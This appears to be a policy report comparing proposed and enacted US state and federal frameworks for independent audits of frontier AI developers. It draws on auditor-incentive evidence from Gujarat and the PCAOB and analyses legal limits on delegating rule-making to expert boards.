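The main federal proposals would require audits and control who performs them. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, both rely on licensed IVOs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set IVOs' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. The Center would also review their findings, refer cases to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke licenses. IVOs would check twice a year whether the company complied and whether its safety framework was adequate.

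Anthropic published its own proposal in the same month. It would require developers to start working regularly with at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's assessment of each risk and whether the developer's redactions were justified. Confidentiality duties would protect trade secrets and national security, but the developer could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

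Anthropic would have to undergo these reviews itself, which makes the proposal more credible, but a large company can also afford them more easily than a new rival can. Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it supported outside testing but thought nobody yet knew which standards to test against.

| System | Who must have an audit | Who sets the rules for auditors | Status in December 2026 |
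|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of covered models, yearly from 2026 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody named; "generally accepted" standards | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | Government Operations Agency sets criteria for IVOs | Signed; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
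| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody | The statute, plus any standards the agency adds | Signed; registry due by January 1, 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Frontier developers | A federal licensing system for IVOs | Proposal |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered developers, regularly | Government, which would publish standards and might license evaluators | Company proposal |

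A federal law could also displace the state systems.

### Following the plan, or having a good one

A rule-maker first has to decide what question the auditor answers. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what it had promised or what the law required. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether those measures make the model safe enough.

Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons by asking it 200 multiple-choice questions. If the developer asks all 200 and files the results, it passes a compliance audit. It might still fail an adequacy audit, because a model can score badly on the questions and still guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

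An early version of SB 53 would have had auditors check only whether developers had complied with their own safety protocols. Such an audit is cheaper and produces fewer disputes, but it rewards vague promises. A company can hardly fail if it commits only to "appropriate testing", but it would have a violation on its record if it committed to 12 specific tests and completed 11.

An adequacy audit gives a private firm a lot of discretion to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Two competent evaluators may disagree about an acceptable level of risk, and a developer that gets the stricter evaluator has reason to complain. A board could narrow the disagreement by defining what counts as sufficient evidence. SB 1047 would have let its board do this to some extent by approving rules on how auditors tested compliance with the bill's ban on unreasonable risk. The board could not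 have used those rules to give developers new duties, because the bill fixed what the audit covered.

### Access, publication and failure

The proposals differ most on what auditors get to see and what the public learns.

| Choice | SB 1047 | SB 315 | Great American AI Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to questions |
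| What the public sees | Redacted audit report | High-level summary | Periodic reports on aggregate findings | The evaluator's own review |
| After a bad result | Attorney General may sue | Attorney General may sue | Center may refer the case for enforcement | Published disagreement |

"Materials" in SB 1047 plainly covers documents and test results, but it is less clear whether it includes the model itself or a version without safeguards. The board could have settled this in the first set of rules. An auditor who sees only documents depends on the company's own tests. Using the model may let an auditor discover something the company missed, but giving more people access also creates more ways for the model to be stolen.

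Publishing the full report gives outsiders the most information, but it can also make the report less useful, because employees may say less to an auditor whose notes will appear online. A reasonable compromise is to publish the findings and methods promptly and give the details only to the government. Illinois does roughly this, but the developer writes the "high-level" summary and can leave out a great deal. Anthropic's evaluator would publish its own text, so the developer could not soften the wording.

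A developer that fails an audit might have to fix the problem by a deadline, pay a fine, stop using the model in certain ways or withdraw it. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, Dario Amodei argued that government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model does not meet high safety standards. The proposal's section on evaluators does not include this power. Keeping the power separate from auditing has an advantage, because auditors have less to fear from writing an honest report if it does not automatically stop a product.

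### What happened in Gujarat

In nearly all these systems, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial with 473 industrial plants in the state, which already required environmental audits.

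The researchers left about half of the plants under the existing system, in which each plant hired its own auditor. For the others, they changed the auditors' incentives:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings, known as back-checks.
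4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The back-checks found that about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

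Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest firms. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. Central payment without back-checks might have led auditors to report accurately, or only to do careless work.

This evidence raises doubts about California's approach. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and AB 1405 states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. Neither rule removes an auditor's incentive to please a client who can hire someone else next year, and neither does Illinois's requirement that auditors disclose conflicts.

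SB 1047's board could have used some of the Gujarat design. A rule requiring a second auditor to repeat a random sample of tests would have fit the agency's duty to ensure audits were effective. Its power to assign auditors at random is more doubtful, because the bill required the developer to "retain" an auditor, and a company could have argued that this meant one of its own choice. The agency had no stated power to collect fees for a central fund, so that would probably have needed a new law. Anthropic's proposal comes closest to such a fund, suggesting government money or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

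Three differences limit the comparison with AI. A second engineer can check a smokestack's physical reading the next day, whereas whether safeguards are "adequate" is partly a judgment. The AI equivalents of a reading are narrower, such as a score on a fixed test, a training-compute total or whether a security control is switched on. Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer and two have conflicts of interest, the third would always get the audit. Finally, polluting plants in Gujarat faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could punish them, so an accurate report had consequences.

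### What inspection does for financial audits

A second approach lets companies hire their own auditors but has a public body inspect the auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its five members set audit standards, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve. SB 1047 would have reversed these roles, with a government agency writing the rules and an expert board approving them.

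Researchers can't randomly assign inspections to audit firms, so they look for cases where timing or geography happened to determine which firms could be inspected. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom were based in countries that refused to admit the American inspectors. Auditors who could be inspected more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their courts, although Lamoreaux tried to account for this.

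*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studied how oversight affected investors, using the fact that it began at different times for different companies and auditors. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This doesn't show that the audits themselves improved.

These studies measure audit quality indirectly, so their effect sizes are not comparable with the 80 percent drop in false reports in Gujarat. The direction of the effects is fairly consistent, but inspection has not eliminated poor work. PCAOB staff reported that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. Inspectors pick many audits because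 they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower.

What the inspectors publish also matters. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman (2010) concluded in *Auditing the Auditors* that outsiders learned less about differences between audit firms under this system than under the peer reviews it replaced.

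An AI version of the PCAOB would need inspectors who can open an auditor's working papers and see which tests it ran and which concerns it dropped. SB 1047 gave its board no such power. Under AB 1405, auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, but the agency may investigate only after receiving a report of a violation. Someone would have to notice a weak audit first, and the people best placed to do so are the auditor and a client satisfied with the result. The law does protect auditors' employees who report misconduct. The federal draft is closer to the PCAOB model because the center would review audit results and could revoke a license.

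### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Frontier audits can be expensive even without counting salaries. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in 2026 used about $400,000 of credits supplied by OpenAI. That is 0.08 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which Illinois requires audits, and 0.4 percent of the $100 million in computing costs at which SB 1047 would have applied. If a full audit cost $3 million, the figures would be 0.6 and 3 percent. Large developers can afford this, but it would have been a greater burden for a company that had no sales yet and was covered by SB 1047 because it had spent $100 million of its investors' money on computing.

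The credits also illustrate the problem of independence. There is no sign that they influenced METR, which published findings unflattering to OpenAI. But an investigator that needs the company's resources has to ask it for more if the investigation expands. A pooled fund would let the investigator decide how far to go.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They had an interest in saying so, and requiring audits is one way to create auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still took the point seriously and concluded that California lacked a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards.

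A shortage of audit specialists gets worse when many audits happen at once. Suppose ten developers each need eight specialists for three months. Spread evenly over a year, the audits would occupy 20 people. If all ten developers want their audits in the same quarter, they need 80. A board with power over audit rules could give each company a different due date with almost no extra work.

Strict independence rules shrink the supply of auditors further, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer. AB 1405's 12-month limit is fairly narrow, since it applies only to individuals who were responsible for the subject of the audit. A former employee of one developer can audit a competitor immediately, which eases the shortage but may worry the competitor, whose secrets the auditor will see.

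Under SB 813, the agency must let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements, as far as practicable. A developer could then submit its Illinois audit in California instead of paying for a second one.

### Box-ticking and premature standards

Binding rules can make audits worse if auditors concentrate on whatever is easiest to prove. A rule might require a written security policy, a training course and a quarterly meeting. The auditor can confirm all three in an afternoon, while the company still keeps its model weights on a poorly protected server. As a precaution, AB 1405 requires auditors to report what they did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. A reader can then see that the auditor approved the policy but never tested the server.

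Standards written too early may also lock in a bad method. In 2024, many evaluations involved asking a model questions in a chat window. An auditor following a rule based on that practice would have missed the behavior in the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents worked together. SB 1047's yearly revision would have limited the damage, provided the board approved each new version. Another option is to start with interim standards, as the PCAOB did in April 2003 when it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards, which it replaced over the following years. An AI board would have had fewer existing standards to adopt, but it could have started with rules on independence, access and record-keeping, which depend less on the state of the technology. It could have left the choice of tests open for a year or two.

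If auditors choose their own tests, the public can't compare one company with another. When one auditor reports that a model failed 3 of 50 attempts to plan a cyberattack and another reports "no significant concerns" from different tests, a reader can't tell which model is safer. A common set of tests would make the results comparable, but only until developers began to train their models on similar questions. A board could require every auditor to run a small shared set and let auditors design the rest of the examination. It could keep some of the shared questions secret and replace them each year. SB 1047's specialists in weapons and cybersecurity would have been well suited to choosing those questions if the bill had let them draft rules.

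## Legal limits on a board's rules

A board that could draft its own audit rules would still have to stay within the power its legislature gave it, follow the required procedure and give way to federal law. SB 1047's method of updating thresholds would probably have survived a constitutional challenge. The bill was drafted with less attention to what would happen if the agency or the board failed to act.

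### Letting someone else decide who is regulated

A legislature can leave details to an agency, but it must make the basic policy choices itself. California's courts strike down a delegation only if the legislature leaves fundamental policy questions to others or gives too little direction on how to carry out its policy. The California Supreme Court repeated this test in *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), when it upheld a law that lets a mediator set the terms of a farm's first union contract.

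Courts also consider safeguards against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the same court upheld a proposal that the city of Alhambra pay its firefighters at least the average firefighter's salary in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra had no control over those salaries, but there was a safeguard because Los Angeles had no reason to overpay its own staff.

SB 1047 would probably have passed this test. The legislature decided which harms counted as critical, what developers had to do and how expensive a model had to be before the law applied. It left the agency to update two compute thresholds, which had to cover models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. The board's veto and the duty to consult outsiders were safeguards. The bill's weakest point was that it never defined "significant". If a court had struck down the delegation, the severability clause would have saved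 the rest of the bill, presumably with the original thresholds.

The US Constitution has a separate test, which requires Congress, but not state legislatures, to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court said that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecom companies to subsidize phone and internet service for groups such as rural and low-income households, and the law sets no maximum charge. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. It read the requirement to raise "sufficient" funds to mean that the FCC may raise neither less nor more than the programs need.

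The phrase "significant risk" would work much the same way in a federal copy of SB 1047. A threshold would be too high if it left out many dangerous models and too low if it included many harmless ones. The agency's power would also be clearly limited because it could not change the dollar amounts or the developers' duties.

*Gundy v. United States* (2019) bears more closely on who is regulated. A sex-offender registration law let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted before it was passed had to register. Five of the eight justices who heard the case upheld the law, four of them because they read it as requiring registration as soon as feasible. Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent that the law let a prosecutor decide the duties of half a million people. But he accepted that an agency may find the facts on which a rule's application depends. The amount of compute a dangerous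 model needs is such a fact, but deciding how much risk is "significant" is a policy choice, so a cautious Congress would define the risk itself.

### Public comment and court review

SB 1047 did not exempt the Government Operations Agency from California's Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so a new threshold would have gone through the state's usual steps:

1. The agency publishes its draft, its reasons and an estimate of the economic effects. If these exceed $50 million in a year, it must prepare a fuller assessment first.
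2. Anyone can comment for at least 45 days. If the agency then makes substantial changes, it must allow at least 15 more.
3. The agency answers the objections in writing.
4. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state office, has 30 working days to check that the rule is necessary, clear and within the agency's power. It does not choose a different policy.
5. The rule normally takes effect at the start of a quarter.

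The agency would have had to complete the fourth step by November 30, 2026, for a threshold to apply on January 1, 2027. If it took a month to answer comments, it would have needed to publish the draft by about August 1. The board would also have had to vote at a public meeting, with an agenda published at least ten days earlier. California's open-meetings law prohibits a majority of a state board from settling a question privately by email.

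In an emergency, the agency could have skipped most of these steps. The Office of Administrative Law reviews emergency rules within ten days, and they generally last 180 days unless the agency renews them. But SB 1047 made no emergency exception to the board's approval power, so an emergency rule could not have taken effect before the board voted.

Any interested person could then have challenged the regulation in court. When the legislature gives an agency power to make rules, California courts ask whether the rule is within that power, whether it is reasonably necessary and whether the evidence supports it. A developer could not have overturned a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP just by finding an expert who preferred 8 × 10^25. The developer would have had a better case if the agency had copied the EU's figure without explaining why models above it posed a significant risk.

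The agency's guidance could also have been void as an "underground regulation," meaning one issued without the APA procedure. California law treats a general standard as a regulation if an agency uses it to implement or interpret the law it administers, whatever the agency calls it. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court rejected a labor agency's written policy on overtime pay for this reason. The text of SB 1047 that AGORA reproduces calls for guidance containing "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. Such guidance would probably interpret the law, so the agency would have been wise to put it through the full procedure.

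### Were SB 813's standards advice or regulation?

The California Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint about SB 813, which it said left the status of the proposed commission's standards unclear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber's warning that the commission might develop "quasi-regulatory standards" outside the safeguards that normally apply. The Chamber wanted to know whether the standards had to go through the APA process, what evidence had to support them and how courts would review them.

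If the standards were regulations, the public had a right to comment on them, the commission had to justify them, and companies could challenge them directly. If they were advice, the commission could change them quickly, but nobody had to follow them. The worst outcome for a company would have been a standard that the commission adopted as advice and a court later used to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care.

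The bill ruled out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, which suggests the standards were advisory. But its minimum compliance standards were meant to determine whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, which is close to California's definition of a regulation. A defender of the bill could reply that the commission would not have administered those other laws, so its reading of them was only an opinion. The Chamber's complaint is therefore strong for the minimum standards and weaker for the advanced ones, which described safety beyond what the law required.

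McNerney had made the uncertainty worse in June by removing the commission's power to adopt regulations. If a court had decided that the minimum standards were regulations, the commission might have had no authority to issue them, even if it followed the right procedure. The committee suggested having the commission adopt standards through the APA process, which would have resolved most of the uncertainty but added several months to each standard.

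The signed law dropped the commission, but a court may still consider an audit done in accordance with a standard "identified" under the act. BSA objected that the law does not specify who identifies a standard, or by what criteria or procedure. It feared that companies would buy supposedly voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. It asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the signed law has no such clause. The Government Operations Agency could reduce the uncertainty by issuing a formal regulation that lists the standards it has identified.

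### How federal courts would read an AI statute

Federal agencies must also give notice, accept comments and explain their rules. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

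How closely a court would review a federal frontier AI board's rules would depend on how Congress worded the law. If a statute covered "highly capable models" and an agency announced that this meant any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a court would decide what "highly capable" means and might conclude that the agency had gone too far. If the statute instead covered models "above a compute threshold that the board sets by regulation", Congress would have given the choice to the board, and a court would check only whether the board stayed within its power and gave adequate reasons.

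*Loper Bright* therefore weakens agencies that stretch old or vague laws more than it weakens boards with an explicit power to set a number. It does not bind California courts when they interpret state statutes. Those courts had long given more weight to rules made under a delegated power than to an agency's opinion about what a law means.

### If no new rule takes effect

Under SB 1047, if the agency did not adopt a regulation defining covered models before January 1, 2027, the original definition would have stayed in effect until it did. That definition set compute thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a new model and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, along with cost thresholds.

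The clause refers to a regulation governing both thresholds. If the agency had updated only the training threshold, a literal reading would have left both original figures in place. A parallel clause kept the original fine-tuning figure in the definition of derivatives.

The bill had no such clause for audit rules, so the yearly audits would have gone ahead under its general instruction to follow "best practices".

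| What goes wrong | Compute thresholds | Audit rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agency misses the January 2027 deadline | Original figures | "Best practices" only |
| The board rejects the first regulations, or cannot vote | Original figures, almost certainly | "Best practices" only |
| The board rejects a later yearly update | Figures in the last approved regulation | Last approved regulation |
| A court strikes down the first regulations | Probably the original figures | "Best practices" only |

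The second row is marked "almost certainly" because there may be a gap between a regulation's adoption and its approval. The agency could have avoided that gap by asking the board to vote first.

In the third row, if the 2027 regulation set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 and the board rejected a cut to 3 × 10^25 the next year, 5 × 10^25 would have stayed in force. The threshold would not have returned to 10^26, because regulations normally last until someone amends or repeals them. A board that regretted approving a low threshold could not have raised it by rejecting every later draft.

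Empty seats could have had the same effect as a rejection. California's default rule lets a majority of a group of officers exercise the group's joint power. For a nine-seat board, that most naturally means five members. The Governor's five appointees could have met on their own, but the legislature's four would have needed at least one of them. A Governor who disliked the law could therefore have frozen the thresholds by appointing nobody. It is less clear whether empty seats would have counted toward the total, or whether three votes would have been enough with five members present.

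The U.S. National Labor Relations Board operated for more than two years with only two of its five seats filled. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members could not exercise the board's powers, which put nearly 600 decisions in doubt.

A lawsuit would have helped only a little. An agency usually keeps its power to act after missing a deadline, so a late regulation would have been valid. A court could have ordered the agency to issue a regulation or the board to hold a vote, but it would not normally have told either what to decide.

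SB 1047 could have prevented most deadlocks by treating the agency's proposals as approved if the board did not act by a deadline. In the FCC's program, a private company works out the figures behind the quarterly charge, and they count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. A board with outside experts would need longer, perhaps 60 days. The bill could also have required the board to give written reasons for a rejection, so that the agency knew what to change. Default approval gives the agency a reason to want seats left empty, so it should apply only while the board has enough members to vote.

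### A private watchdog modeled on FINRA

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a different kind of expert body. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates stockbrokers, and would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards.

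AI companies had complained about the government's improvised decisions. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a similar plan the same week, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised it.

Federal law gives FINRA's rules legal force. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, under a system that dates from a 1938 act. When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days, extendable to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or start a longer review. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws. Some routine rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules and review the penalties FINRA imposes. After that review, a broker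 can go to court.

This supervision is the main defense against the argument that Congress may not give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised system in which the industry proposed prices and a public commission approved them. *Consumers' Research* followed the same reasoning, because the private company that calculated the figures answered to the FCC.

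Courts are more doubtful about private enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision, but otherwise let FINRA's case against the firm continue. The court did not finally decide Alpine's other argument, that FINRA's officials used government power without being appointed and removable as the Constitution requires.

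If an AI watchdog blocked a model's release and the SEC took six months to review the decision, the developer might lose its lead over competitors even if the SEC overturned the block. It would be safer for the watchdog to recommend blocks and a public agency to order them. That agency would need enough AI specialists to question the watchdog's work, but the SEC's expertise is in finance.

The plan would need an act of Congress to work like FINRA. Existing securities law neither requires AI developers to join such a body nor lets the SEC approve safety rules for models. Without a new law, the body could bind only companies that agreed to join. Eastland and Cook's report also does not make clear whether the body would be private. If it were a public agency, the objection about private power would not apply, but the limits on protecting its members from removal would.

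Outside reactions were cautious. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the plan's success would depend on design choices then being made. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepted a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argued that they could not replace public oversight. FINRA's example supports that view, since its rules depend on a public agency at almost every step.

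The plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in July, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The administration does not appear to have published a version since, and has instead created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the role of the federal government. Counting from the October 4 announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. Clayton has experience supervising FINRA, having chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. But ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted tighter AI regulation, and a watchdog with compulsory membership would tighten it considerably.

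### Why the EU panel cannot legislate

The EU's treaties would prevent the AI Act from giving its Scientific Panel the Commission's power to change the compute threshold. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law delegate the power to change its "non-essential elements", but names only the Commission as the recipient. The EU's highest court has allowed EU agencies to make some binding decisions within tightly defined limits, but the panel is an advisory group, not an agency.

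The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. Before making a change, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. These experts are separate from the panel.

In the EU, a change such as a new threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council blocks it, which is difficult. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so absent members in effect count in the Commission's favor. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a new threshold would have needed the board's approval.

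### What federal preemption would leave

A state board's rules also have to give way to valid federal law, a principle known as preemption. SB 1047 included a clause to this effect, and it also made an exception for federal contracts whose terms strictly conflicted with the bill. That exception would have applied only to work under the contract, so a developer selling the same model to the public would still have had to comply with the bill.

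Technology companies want Congress to go further and replace state AI laws with one national system. TechNet made part of this argument when it opposed SB 813. It warned that developers would face conflicting ideas of best practice, and cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

The leading federal bill has moved in the other direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only less stringent state laws. The federal rules would then set a minimum, and a state board could still approve stricter ones.

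Suppose the federal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A state board could approve a threshold of 5 × 10^25, which would cover more models. If it approved 2 × 10^26, developers of models between the two thresholds would still have to follow the federal law. The laws would be harder to compare if the state covered more models but required only one audit a year and federal law required two. Courts might compare them one provision at a time, in which case the state could keep its threshold but lose its audit schedule, or as a whole, in which case it would be unclear which was stricter. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying in the bill how courts should compare the laws.

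Broader preemption would leave a state board much less to decide. If Congress barred states from regulating the safety of frontier models, the board could not set thresholds or audit rules for private developers. It might still advise the state on which models its agencies should buy, or study incidents and report to the legislature.

Federal agencies can also try to displace state rules without a new act of Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that companies might break federal law by following Colorado's AI anti-discrimination act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That argument has little to do with compute thresholds or safety audits. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept the agency's reading.

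Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed her changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, she will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but their 56 senators will be four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.
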